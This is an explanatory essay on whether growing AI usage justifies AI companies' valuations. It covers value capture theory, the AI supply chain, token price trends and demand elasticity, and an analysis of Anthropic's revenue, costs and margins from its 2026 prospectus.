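# Does Growth in AI Use Justify the Valuations of AI Companies?

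## Why growing use and company returns are separate questions

AI companies build, run or sell access to artificial intelligence systems, the best known of which are the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants. Model providers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, train these models and sell access to them. Other companies make the chips, own the data centres, or write workplace software that uses the models. A company's valuation is the price investors put on the whole company. For a listed company, this is the share price times the number of shares. For a private company, it is based on the price in the latest funding round.

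AI companies' current sales are small relative to their valuations. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, when it was taking in about $2 billion a month (Peterson 2026, *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*). The investor accounts that Peterson collected emphasise adoption by businesses and the complex work that customers now give to AI agents. Such demand is a good sign for the technology, but shareholders' returns also depend on the price customers pay, the cost of serving them, how long the profits last, and what the shareholders paid for their shares.

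### One task at two prices

Suppose a buyer would pay up to $100 for an AI system to check a contract, and serving the request costs the provider $5. The transaction then produces $95 of benefit, regardless of who receives it. Value creation is the total benefit a product brings its users minus the cost of supplying it. Value capture is the part that a given company keeps as profit, and consumer surplus is the benefit users get beyond what they pay. Textbooks such as Lumen Learning call the sum of the buyers' and sellers' parts social surplus.

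If the provider charges $60, the buyer keeps $40 of the $95 and the provider keeps $55. If the provider charges $8, the buyer keeps $92 and the provider $3. The provider has checked the same contract equally well, and a count of usage would be identical. To earn $55 at the lower price, though, the provider would have to check more than 18 contracts instead of one. (In practice a price of $8 would also attract contracts that nobody would pay $60 to have checked, so total benefit would rise. The provider's profit might or might not rise with it.)

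Whether the price settles near $60 or near $8 depends largely on what the buyer could do instead. In *The Added-Value Theory of Business*, published in strategy+business, Adam Brandenburger and Barry Nalebuff define a company's added value as the total value created with the company minus the total created without it. They argue that under unfettered competition, no company can capture more than this amount. Brandenburger and Stuart, in *Value-Based Business Strategy*, derive the same limit from cooperative game theory, under certain conditions.

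The two prices fit that definition. If the buyer's only alternative is a freelance lawyer who needs $60 to do the job, the economy without the AI provider would still produce $40 of benefit, so the provider's added value is $95 minus $40, or $55. If a rival AI company can do the same check at a cost of $8, there would be $92 of benefit without the first provider, and its added value drops to $3 even though its model is as good as before. If the rival's costs were also $5, the first provider's added value would be zero.

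Brandenburger and Nalebuff use the example of the glass in a laptop screen. Laptops cannot exist without it, so the added value of glass in general is enormous. But several companies make it, so the added value of any one maker's glass is only pennies. A maker whose glass broke slightly less often than its rivals' could earn dollars per machine. Similarly, we can infer very little about what a business will pay a particular AI model supplier from the fact that it cannot do without AI.

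Economists have tried to measure this split across whole economies. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004) summarises a study by the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated that innovators in American business since the Second World War captured about 2.2 percent of the total surplus from their innovations. He estimated that an innovator takes about 7 percent of the benefit in the first year, and that the extra profit then shrinks by about 20 percent a year as patents lapse, competitors copy the innovation, and better products appear. Nordhaus also calculated what the technology boom of the late 1990s would have been worth to shareholders. The gain would have been $6 trillion, close to the actual rise in share values from 1995 to 2000, if entrepreneurs could keep 90 percent of the surplus, but $400 billion under his own estimates.

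The 2.2 percent figure is an average, and it includes only profit above the normal return on investment and risk. The share varies widely between industries. Drug companies with strong patents can keep a large fraction of the gains, while the gains from better weather forecasting, where the knowledge is public, go to users through lower prices. The average therefore can't be used to predict what a particular AI company will keep, but it is a reason to ask for evidence before assuming that the share will be large.

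### What each layer sells to the next

Several companies usually help produce a single AI product, and they divide the sellers' part of the benefit among themselves. These companies are usually described as forming a stack of layers. Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti (2026) distinguish five layers in *Global giants in the AI supply chain*, a bulletin of the Bank for International Settlements: computing power, infrastructure, data tools, models and applications.

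Money in the AI industry flows from the customers who use AI applications back to the companies that make chips and chipmaking equipment. A law firm, for example, pays a software company for a contract-checking application. The software company pays a model provider to use its model, usually by the token, a small unit of text used for billing. The model provider pays for training data and rents computing capacity from a cloud company, often one of the hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google). The cloud company fills its data centres with chips from designers such as Nvidia. Those designers rely on TSMC to manufacture the chips and on SK Hynix and others for memory, and the manufacturers rely on ASML for the machines that print the circuits. Each supplier's revenue is therefore a cost to its customer, and apart from what investors put in, all the money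 has to come from end customers such as the law firm.

Few of the large companies stay in one layer. Frost and colleagues find that Nvidia, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Amazon and a handful of others are present in most or all of the five layers, either selling to outsiders or building for their own use, while the specialist chip and memory makers mostly just supply hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic build frontier models but sell little computing or cloud capacity to others. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 13,000 public documents to trace links among about 9,700 organisations, and concludes that the industry is better described as a network than as a line. Some of the links are circular, as when one company invests in a second, which invests in a third, which invests in the first. A cloud company can rent computing capacity to a model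 provider, own shares in it, sell its models and compete with it at the same time.

According to Peterson, Anthropic's accounts for 2025 show that 47 percent of its revenue came through cloud companies' marketplaces. Anthropic paid about 16 percent of those sales in distribution fees, or roughly $351 million on $2.16 billion. In return, the cloud companies acted as sales agents and helped to find the customers. But if a growing share of sales went through such channels, Anthropic's revenue would grow faster than the cash it keeps.

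### Teece on scarce complementary assets

The economist David Teece explained in 1986 why innovators often profit less than the companies around them. *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a book chapter in which he revised the argument, opens with the CAT scanner, which produces cross-sectional images of the body. The British company EMI invented the scanner and introduced it in the United States in 1973. It was far more sophisticated than most hospital equipment, so hospitals needed training and servicing that EMI could not readily supply. General Electric and Technicare already had service networks, sales forces and a reputation with hospitals, and once the scanner was on the market they could take it apart and copy its essential features. By 1978 Technicare had overtaken EMI, and General Electric soon overtook Technicare. In 1979, the year EMI's engineer Godfrey Hounsfield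 shared the Nobel Prize, the failure of the scanner business forced EMI to accept a rescue by another company.

EMI lacked what Teece calls complementary assets, which are the things an innovation needs besides know-how before customers will pay for it, such as manufacturing, distribution, marketing and after-sales support. Teece argues that who profits depends on how well patents, secrecy or sheer difficulty protect the innovation from copying, and on whether the complementary assets are generic, so that an innovator can hire them from many suppliers, or specialised and scarce. An innovator whose product is hard to copy can license it or take its time building what it lacks. When rivals can copy the product and somebody else owns a scarce asset that every seller needs, the owner of that asset can bargain for most of the profit and, Teece writes, could conceivably take all of it in the extreme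 case.

While rival designs still differ widely, buyers choose on design, and complementary assets such as manufacturing and distribution matter less. Once the industry settles on a dominant design, companies compete on price, and who earns money depends on access to those assets. By this reasoning, the more alike competing AI models become, the more the profit should go to whoever controls chips, data centres or existing relationships with business customers.

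Teece (2018) argues in *Profiting from innovation in the digital economy* that the pioneers of technologies used in many industries typically capture only a tiny fraction of the value. He names AI as one of these technologies. No single company has the assets to exploit such a technology in every industry, so the pioneer has to sell or license it to others, and its bargaining position is weak because everyone knows it could not do their work itself. For example, the British glassmaker Pilkington had strong patents on the float process, which by 1974 had cut the cost of making glass by about 75 percent. It licensed the process for 6 percent of revenues, and most of the benefit went to other manufacturers and to consumers.

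Teece picked these cases to illustrate the mechanism, and they do not establish how often innovators lose. He says losing is not inevitable; Intel invented the microprocessor and still had a leading position more than thirty years later. He also warns that the scarce asset can be hard to identify and can change over time. Applying his argument to AI means asking what a company in each layer owns that the others need and cannot get elsewhere. For a model provider, that might be the model itself, if rivals cannot match it. The provider might also try to acquire the assets it lacks, and Frost and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic are building up computing capacity through partnerships and investment deals. Doing so takes a great deal of capital, which must also earn a return.

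### From revenue to a return

Accounts record captured value in stages. Revenue is what a company earns from sales before subtracting any costs. The U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission's *Beginners' Guide to Financial Statement* (2007) compares subtracting those costs to walking down a staircase, with one kind of cost deducted at each step. The first step deducts the direct cost of serving customers, and the share of revenue left is the gross margin. In the contract example, if the $5 is the whole direct cost, the gross margin is 92 percent at a price of $60 and 37.5 percent at $8. Later steps deduct research, marketing, administration, interest and tax, which leaves net profit.

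Profit and cash can differ widely, especially in a business that buys expensive equipment. If a company pays $10 billion upfront for chips it expects to use for five years, its accounts may show a cost of $2 billion a year, called depreciation. Free cash flow is the cash left after operating costs, taxes and investment, including capital expenditure on long-lived assets such as chips, so it reflects the full $10 billion when the company pays. A growing AI company can therefore report a profit and still need new money from investors every year.

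Return on invested capital compares a company's operating profit with the money invested to earn it. The discount rate is the yearly return investors require, given what they could earn elsewhere at similar risk. Investors use it to convert future cash into today's value. For example, $100 that arrives in ten years is worth about $39 today at a discount rate of 10 percent, and about $25 at 15 percent.

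Mauboussin and Callahan (2024) show how an investment's value depends on both rates. If investors require 7 percent, and a company invests $100 in something that earns $7 a year forever, the investment is worth $100 and the owners are no richer. If it earns more than 7 percent, it is worth more than it cost, and if it earns less, it is worth less. Growth therefore makes owners richer only when the return is above the required rate, which is why, as Mauboussin and Callahan point out elsewhere, some very large markets offer poor prospects to the companies that serve them. Finance writers also call a return above the required rate "value creation," but this meaning is much narrower than the $95 in the contract example, most of which may never reach a shareholder.

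Even a company that meets this standard can be a bad investment. A business that will pay its owners $10 a year forever is worth $100 to someone who requires a 10 percent annual return. Anyone who buys it for $200 will earn 5 percent a year, however well the managers do their jobs. Damodaran (2017) distinguishes in general between good companies and good investments, and adds that a bad company can be a good investment if it is cheap enough.

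Between 1999 and 2009, the retailer Home Depot increased its revenue by 11 percent a year and earned attractive returns on its capital, yet its shares lost half their value. McKinsey's *Why Value Value?* (2010) attributes most of the fall to the starting price. To justify the company's 1999 market value of $132 billion, revenue would have had to grow by 26 percent a year for 15 years, a 32-fold increase. By contrast, investors expected little of the German car-parts supplier Continental at the start of 2003, and those who bought its shares then earned 74 percent a year for three years. About a third of that return came because investors became less pessimistic.

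### The chain from usage to value

Put together, these pieces make a chain of three calculations:

- usage × price = revenue
- revenue − costs and investment = cash
- cash × how long it lasts, discounted = value

Strong usage establishes only the first term of the first line. A hypothetical provider shows how much the other terms matter. At first, it sells a billion contract checks a year at $8 each, and each check costs $5 to serve. It spends another $2 billion a year on research, equipment and everything else. Its investors require a 10 percent return.

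| | Starting point | Usage doubles, price holds | Usage doubles, price falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks per year | 1 billion | 2 billion | 2 billion |
| Price per check | $8 | $8 | $6.50 |
| Revenue | $8 billion | $16 billion | $13 billion |
| Cost of serving | $5 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Other costs and investment | $2 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Free cash flow | $1 billion | $4 billion | $1 billion |
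| Value if the cash lasts for ever | $10 billion | $40 billion | $10 billion |
| Value if it lasts five years | $3.8 billion | $15.2 billion | $3.8 billion |

If the price holds, doubling usage quadruples the cash, because other spending does not have to grow. Optimists about AI companies hope for this outcome, and the arithmetic is sound. If the price falls by $1.50, revenue still grows by more than 60 percent, but the cash does not grow. If the cost of serving also fell by $1.50, the provider would be back to $4 billion. If an investor had bought the whole company for $20 billion and the cash lasted forever, the investment would be worth twice the purchase price in the first case and half of it in the second, even though usage doubled in both.

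## Turning usage figures into revenue

For the hypothetical provider, revenue was the number of contract checks times the price of a check. Real AI companies rarely publish both numbers. They announce how many people use a product, how many subscriptions they have sold, how many tokens their models process, or what their recent sales would total over a year. Calculating revenue from each of these figures requires different additional information.

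### What the usual measures leave out

User counts include people who pay nothing, and they give someone who asks one question a week the same weight as someone who runs a coding agent all day. Measuring how often people use AI helps with the second problem. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, that near-daily AI use has more than doubled. But subscribers on a flat monthly fee pay the same however often they log in.

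Paid seats, which are subscriptions a business buys for individual employees, are closer to revenue. Multiplying the number of seats by the monthly fee and subtracting any discounts gives subscription sales. But a seat count doesn't measure how heavily people use each seat. Peterson cites OpenAI research on firms that already had ChatGPT Enterprise, its subscription for large businesses, in June 2025. By March 2026, those firms were generating roughly four times as many output tokens. If their seat numbers and fees stayed the same, OpenAI would have earned nothing extra from the increase and would have had to pay for the additional computing.

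Customers pay by the token when their software sends requests directly to a model through an application programming interface, or API. Token prices vary widely. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that the median model charges three times as much for a token it writes as for a token it reads. Prices differ even more between models. The software company Vercel runs a gateway that passes requests from its customers' applications to many companies' models. According to *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026), open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, processed 56 percent of the gateway's tokens in August 2026 but accounted for only 14 percent of estimated spending. These shares imply that the average open-weight token cost about an eighth as much as the average proprietary token.

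The same growth in usage can produce very different changes in revenue, depending on which customers and models account for it. Suppose a provider processes 100 trillion tokens a month. Free users and flat-fee subscribers account for 40 trillion. API customers buy 45 trillion on a small model at $0.20 per million and 15 trillion on a large one at $3 per million, so API revenue is $9 million plus $45 million, or $54 million a month. Total usage then grows by 50 percent. If all the growth comes from free users, API revenue stays at $54 million. If it all comes from API customers using the small model, API revenue rises 19 percent, to $64 million. If it all comes from API customers using the large model, API revenue nearly quadruples, to $204 million.

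Run-rate revenue, which scales a recent month's or quarter's sales up to a year, avoids this problem because it already includes the price. It has other problems, and comparing the main providers reveals some of them.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published run rate | above $47 billion (May 2026) | about $24 billion (March 2026) | – |
| Share of US businesses on Ramp that pay for its AI (July 2026) | 43.5% | 39.7% | 6.2% |
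| Share of tokens on Vercel's gateway (July 2026) | 29.8% | 12.8% | 10.7% |
| Ramp customers' average price per million tokens (early September 2026) | 90 cents | 48 cents | – |

The two figures in the first row are two months apart, so they don't establish that Anthropic is twice OpenAI's size. *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (Patience, 2026) lists Anthropic's run rate as $9 billion at the end of 2025, $14 billion in February, $19 billion in March, $30 billion in April and $47 billion in late May. Anthropic was still behind OpenAI in March. OpenAI's figure is probably also well out of date. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in September that revenue from businesses had grown by 32 percent between June and July alone.

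Ramp, which handles corporate spending, compiles its adoption index from the bills of more than 70,000 American business customers. Those customers tend to be smaller companies, as 凤凰网's *7月美国AI消费* (2026), a Chinese news report on the index, notes. The index also undercounts Google, because some businesses get its AI with the Workspace office suite and receive no separate bill. A company that spends $50 a month on Anthropic counts the same as one that spends $5 million.

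### The price of a fixed result and the price of an average token

AI prices are falling quickly, but the rate depends on what one holds constant. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises Epoch AI's attempt to measure the cost of a fixed level of performance. Epoch calculated the cheapest way to reach a given score on each of five benchmarks, covering mathematics, hard sciences and games of skill such as chess, at different points over three years. The cost fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or about 13-fold a year.

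In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for four hundredths of a cent. The cost of reaching a given level of performance fell 7- to 10-fold a year for games and 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics. Costs fell at a rate of 75-fold a year when a level was new, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before competition and better technology bring the price down.

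Other estimates differ widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at 5- to 10-fold a year, and cites earlier estimates ranging from about 3-fold for one mathematics benchmark to 1,000-fold for some performance levels. Roodman and Bye themselves warn that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. Nils Lehr, a reader of their summary, commented that some of the fall may reflect investors covering providers' losses, in which case prices have dropped further than costs.

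A 13-fold fall in the cost of a score is less alarming for revenue because most customers move to newer models instead of continuing to buy that score. Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models*, reports that most traffic on Vercel's gateway runs on models less than two months old. Demirer and colleagues show how this holds up the average price. Proprietary models usually keep their launch price while on sale, and the next version often arrives at about the same price, as Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet did after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A buyer who always takes the latest version gets a better model for the same money, while last year's quality becomes much cheaper elsewhere in the market. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, the price of GPT-4-level performance fell about a thousandfold in two years. Yet through 2025 the average price that buyers paid stayed near $1 per million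 tokens read, and moved between about $2 and $4 per million tokens written.

Agents affect spending differently, by raising the number of tokens used in each job. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) calculates the cost of a completed task by multiplying the cost of the tokens read and written by the number of attempts the model needs. Its representative agent task reads 60,000 tokens and writes 12,000. Tunguz's *There's not enough AI* (2026) gives the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as $5 per million tokens read and $30 per million written. At those prices, one attempt at the task costs 66 cents, while a short question that takes 1,000 tokens to ask and 500 to answer costs 2 cents. If Sol's prices fell by 90 percent and a customer switched from such questions to such agent tasks, each task would still cost more than three times what each question had cost before.

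Newer models can use more tokens for the same kind of request. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, used about twelve times as many tokens per request as its predecessor. *The Price of Progress* finds that the price of reaching a fixed score falls each year, while the cost of running the best available models rises 3- to 18-fold.

The average price per token started to fall in mid-2026. Ramp's customers paid $1.15 per million tokens at the peak in March and 68 cents by early September, a drop of 41 percent, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*. Ramp's chief economist, Ara Kharazian, attributed the drop to price cuts and customers switching to cheaper models. OpenAI had cut the price of Luna by 80 percent, and some companies had begun steering employees away from the most advanced models by default.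 Those models' share of usage fell from 53 to 45 percent between early August and September.

On Vercel's gateway, the average price rose by almost 20 percent in May, stayed flat in June and fell by 13.6 percent in July. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports a further fall of 23.2 percent in August. Together, these changes leave the August price about a fifth below April's, though Vercel revises its methods and this estimate is approximate. At Epoch's rate, the cost of reaching a fixed score would have fallen by 57 percent over the same four months.

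### OpenAI's July on one gateway

OpenAI's token volume on the gateway grew by about 98 percent between June and July 2026. Over the same month, the average price of an OpenAI token fell by 42 percent, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). The total value of OpenAI's tokens therefore rose by only about 15 percent (1.98 × 0.58 ≈ 1.15).

The average price could fall without a price cut because 85 percent of the added tokens went to GPT-5-Nano, the cheapest model in its family. In the example, that is 83 of the 98 new tokens. If the other 15 sold at June's average price, they would account for nearly all of the increase in value. Vercel calculates that the average price across the whole gateway would have stayed roughly flat in July if customers had kept June's mix of models.

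OpenAI still grew 15 percent in a month, which is very fast. The figures give no sign that large numbers of customers stopped paying for expensive models. But a forecast that treated the near-doubling of tokens as a near-doubling of sales would be badly wrong.

Data from one gateway also give only a partial view of OpenAI as a company. Vercel values each request at the published price, so its spending figures miss any discounts, and they exclude ChatGPT subscriptions and requests sent directly to OpenAI. The gateway's customers can switch models by changing one line of code, which probably makes them more sensitive to price than most buyers. Shares also change sharply from month to month. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, went from under 1 percent of tokens in April to a quarter in July. In Ramp's data, only 3.6 percent of businesses use open-source or Chinese models at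 all, though some of the difference arises because this figure counts companies rather than tokens. The two sources do agree about OpenAI's direction, as Ramp's customers paid OpenAI 38 percent less per token in early September than at the start of August.

### Whether cheaper AI raises total spending

Optimists accept that prices are falling and argue that demand will more than make up for it. They often cite the economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal because people would find many new uses for cheaper power. Tunguz, a venture capitalist, calls this effect, known as the Jevons paradox, a hallmark of the AI era. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, speaks of "two exponentials": the growth in computing that models need as they become more complex, and the growth in the number of people and agents using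 them.

Whether a price cut raises total spending depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage change in the quantity people buy for each 1 percent change in price. Economists usually write it as a negative number, since people buy less when the price rises. If the elasticity stays constant at some size *e*, multiplying the price by *x* multiplies spending by *x* to the power of (1 − *e*). Spending therefore rises after a price cut only when *e* is greater than one. Halving the price would have these effects:

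| Size of elasticity | Tokens bought | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | +46% | −27% |
| 1.00 | +100% | no change |
| 1.11 | +116% | +8% |
| 2.00 | +300% | +100% |

Changes in price and volume on Vercel's gateway don't reveal the elasticity of demand, because demand was also growing for other reasons and the average price moved with the models people chose. In July, the price fell by 13.6 percent and volume rose by 59 percent, which would imply an elasticity above 3. But Vercel's *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026) reports that in May the price rose by almost 20 percent and volume also rose by 20 percent. Read the same way, the May figures would imply that customers buy more tokens because they cost more, which is implausible.

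Demirer and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of price. They collected OpenRouter's public price and usage data from its website and the Internet Archive, and checked many of their wider market findings against company-level records from Microsoft's Azure cloud. They estimated elasticities using only open-source models on OpenRouter, because several hosting companies often sell the same model at different prices. When a host changes its price for the same model, a change in its sales is unlikely to reflect a difference in quality.

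The estimates use 32,539 observations, each covering one host's sales of one model on one day. A simple comparison of hosts and models on the same date gave a price elasticity of −0.55. That figure is biased because better models tend to cost more and sell more, which makes buyers look less sensitive to price than they are. Adjusting for each model's average popularity gave −1.08. The preferred version also adjusted for each host's usual sales of each model and for daily swings in demand for that model, and gave −1.11. A host that cuts its price by 10 percent can therefore expect to sell about 11 or 12 percent more tokens.

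Demirer and colleagues read this result as evidence against the Jevons argument, although it looks like narrow support for it. When one host cuts its price, some of the tokens it gains come from rival hosts of the same model and add nothing to the total. That source of growth would disappear if every host cut its price at once, so the elasticity for the whole market must be smaller than the figure for a single host. The single-host estimate of −1.11 is barely above one in magnitude and, with a standard error of 0.22, is statistically indistinguishable from −1. A general price cut would therefore reduce total spending in the short run.

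This evidence is limited because OpenRouter's customers are disproportionately young companies and app developers. The marketplace's software also chooses the host for some requests, partly on price, so some of the response may come from an algorithm. Demirer and colleagues cannot fully rule out other influences on prices. Most importantly, they measured reactions from one day to the next, which would miss a company that needs a year to redesign its customer service around AI. They accept that Jevons effects could operate over longer periods, and they cite an estimate that business spending on API access rose from $3.5 billion at the start of 2025 to $8.4 billion by the middle of the year. That growth is compatible with the Jevons argument but does not prove it, since models were improving throughout and the average token on OpenRouter was not getting much cheaper.

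Even at an elasticity of 1.11, a provider that halved its price would earn only 8 percent more revenue while serving more than twice as many tokens.

### When the revenue figure itself misleads

A provider's announced revenue reflects both usage and price, but it may be a run rate, which projects recent sales over a full year, rather than revenue recorded over a year. Anthropic ended 2025 with a run rate of $9 billion, but Peterson reports that its recorded revenue for the year was nearly $4.6 billion. Both numbers can be right, because a fast-growing company sells far more in December than in January. The choice of measure changes how expensive the company looks. At the $965 billion valuation of May 2026, investors were paying about 20 times that month's run rate and about 210 times the revenue recorded for 2025.

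A run rate also assumes that the chosen month is typical. Among the 1 percent of Ramp's customers that spend the most on AI, median spending per employee rose from under $5,000 in June 2026 to $7,400 in July. Multiplied by 12, the June figure gives less than $60,000 per employee a year, and the July figure gives almost $89,000. In August, these companies cut their spending per employee by nearly 10 percent. Roytburg reports that these companies account for about 80 percent of the revenue OpenAI and Anthropic get from businesses, so the run rate can shift when a few customers change their spending.

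Sales through cloud companies raise a separate difficulty. When a customer buys $1 of tokens through a cloud marketplace, Anthropic records the full dollar as revenue and lists the cloud company's share as a marketing cost. Accountants call this gross reporting. OpenAI treats Microsoft as the main seller of its models on Azure and records only its own cut, about 20 cents in Patience's example, which is net reporting. American accounting rules permit both. (Peterson notes that an April 2026 amendment ended Microsoft's revenue-share payments to OpenAI, so the 20 cents may describe only earlier sales.)

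Subtracting the distribution fees that Anthropic paid in 2025 would lower its revenue for the year by about 8 percent, much less than the fivefold inflation the example suggests. The larger distortion is in OpenAI's revenue, which could greatly understate what Azure customers spent on its models. A comparison of the money each company receives should subtract the fees from Anthropic's figure, while a comparison of what customers spend on each company's models should instead add the rest of the Azure sales to OpenAI's. The issue remained in the first half of 2026, when cloud marketplaces still brought in nearly half of Anthropic's revenue, according to *The biggest surprises in Anthropic's IPO* (Fried, 2026).

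Software investors pay high prices for annual recurring revenue, which traditionally meant subscriptions that customers could be expected to renew. A commentary in Fortune criticizes AI companies for now also counting one-off contracts and contracts whose value depends on volume or results, which are much harder to predict. Many of Anthropic's customers pay by usage and have made no multiyear commitment, according to Fried, and its five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Customers who pay by usage may well keep buying, and may buy more each month in a growing market, but they can also spend less the next month without cancelling anything. Friar has said that OpenAI would like to stop counting tokens and charge businesses only for completed work, which would make token volumes an even poorer guide to its sales.

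Anthropic disclosed in the prospectus for its share sale that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who were breaking its policies or terms of service. At the May run rate, that would be $2.4 billion to $3.3 billion a year. Fried reports that some outside experts attribute much of it to distillation, in which a developer sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. If they are right, Anthropic is earning revenue by helping competitors train their models, and would lose that revenue if it blocked them.

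## Working out what a model provider keeps after its costs

A model provider has to pay for computing, staff and sales commissions before its owners receive any of its revenue. Outsiders had to estimate Anthropic's costs from leaks until it prepared to sell shares to the public, which in the United States requires a detailed prospectus. The first public version, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), appeared on October 26, and an amendment a week later added third-quarter figures.

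Anthropic lost $80.7 billion, lost $693 million, or made $1.6 billion in the first half of 2026, depending on which line of its accounts is used. Each figure is correct but leaves out different costs.

### From revenue to an $80.7 billion loss

| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $ billion | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 16.29 | 100% |
| Compute and infrastructure | −8.95 | 55% |
| Sales, marketing and partnerships | −3.17 | 19% |
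| Staff and other operating costs | −4.86 | 30% |
| Operating loss | −0.69 | 4% |
| Change in value of convertible notes and similar instruments | −72.39 | |
| Other items | −7.67 | |
| Net loss | −80.75 | |

Computing capacity, most of it rented, is Anthropic's largest operating cost, at $8.95 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments*, 2026). A year earlier, Anthropic was spending about twice its revenue on computing (Zinner, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, 2026). Spending on sales, marketing and partnerships rose from $120 million in the first half of 2025 to $3.17 billion a year later. *Anthropic Spends $2.7 Billion On Channel Partners Ahead Of IPO* (Haranas, 2026) attributes most of the increase to fees for channel partners, the companies that sell Claude on Anthropic's behalf. After staff and all other costs, Anthropic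 lost about 4 cents on each dollar of revenue.

Nearly all of the net loss comes from the way Anthropic raised money. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, attributes $72.4 billion of it to convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose a startup worth $1 billion borrows $10 million, and the lender can swap the loan for 1 percent of the company. If the startup's valuation rises to $3 billion, that 1 percent is worth $30 million, and the startup has to record the extra $20 million as a loss even though it has paid nothing. Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February 2026 to $965 billion in May, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra.

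Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, dismisses the $72.4 billion charge because the notes have in effect already turned into shares. Other shareholders do lose something, since the noteholders get a stake in a much more valuable company, but investors can account for that by including the noteholders' shares in the share count. Deducting the charge from profit as well would count the same cost twice.

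*The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives* (Damodaran, 2026) puts the operating loss at over $8 billion, but this is roughly the net loss with only the note charge removed. It still includes the $7.67 billion of other items, which come below the operating line, where companies record interest, tax and other financing costs.

Anthropic adds back $2.3 billion of stock pay and non-cash charitable donations to turn the operating loss into the adjusted profit of $1.6 billion. In the third quarter, it had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of nearly $17 billion. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that expenses included $2.0 billion for matching donations. Stock pay was $1.1 billion. Adding both back gives an adjusted profit of about $2.5 billion, or 15 percent of revenue.

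Stock pay is a cost to shareholders, even though the usual argument for leaving it out is that no cash leaves the company. Every new share reduces the portion that existing owners hold, and if Anthropic stopped handing out shares, it would have to pay its engineers in cash or lose many of them. Figures in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) show that stock pay made up almost two-thirds of the $1.7 billion that Anthropic spent on staff in the quarter. Adding back the donations but counting stock pay as a cost gives a margin of about 8 percent. That is probably the best of these measures of what shareholders keep, provided the donations don't recur. They might, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation and must balance its shareholders' financial interests against those of others.

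Cash flow looks better than any of these profit figures. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, calculates that Anthropic took in $3.93 billion from operations in the first half and spent only $482 million on equipment, leaving free cash flow of about $3.45 billion. Cash can exceed profit because of timing, for instance when customers pay in advance. Equipment spending was low because Anthropic's suppliers bought most of the chips. Damodaran notes that almost none of the investment in computing power appears in Anthropic's own accounts yet. It appears instead as commitments to pay rent in later years.

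### How much of the compute bill goes on serving customers

Gross margin subtracts only the direct cost of serving customers, but Anthropic's compute spending also covers research and training new models. Sacra therefore warns that the ratio of revenue to compute spending does not establish a gross margin. The ratio does set a lower limit on what is left after paying for the computing needed to serve customers, because total compute spending includes that cost.

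| Share of compute spent on serving customers | Margin after serving compute, second quarter | Margin after serving compute, third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 52% | 42% |
| 70% | 66% | 59% |
| 40% | 81% | 77% |

Before the filing, Rolfes (2026) estimated Anthropic's second-quarter gross margin at about 44 percent in *Anthropic*, a research note from the data company PitchBook. That is below the 52 percent it would have been even if every chip had been serving customers. Either the estimate was too low, or it included direct costs besides computing.

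Even people inside the company have to use judgement to divide the computing bill. A provider has to rent enough chips for the busiest hour of the day, and it can train models on them at night. The accountants could charge the night hours to research, or they could count the whole rental as a cost of serving customers, because the provider needs that many chips to meet peak demand. They also have to decide whether answering free users is a cost of serving customers or a marketing expense. A company that wants to report a high gross margin would charge the night hours to research and the free users to marketing. These choices can move the gross margin by tens of percentage points without changing the operating profit.

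Marketplace fees have a similar effect. Suppose a customer spends $100 on Claude through a cloud marketplace, the marketplace keeps $16, and the computing costs $48. Anthropic books the whole $100 as revenue and counts the $16 as a selling cost, so its gross margin on the sale is 52 percent. If it booked only the $84 it receives, the margin would be 43 percent. Either way, it has $36 left. OpenAI told investors and its own staff that Anthropic's method inflated revenue by billions of dollars, according to 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, a Chinese report on the draft prospectus. Anthropic replied that it is the main seller under accounting rules because it sets the price and delivers the service.

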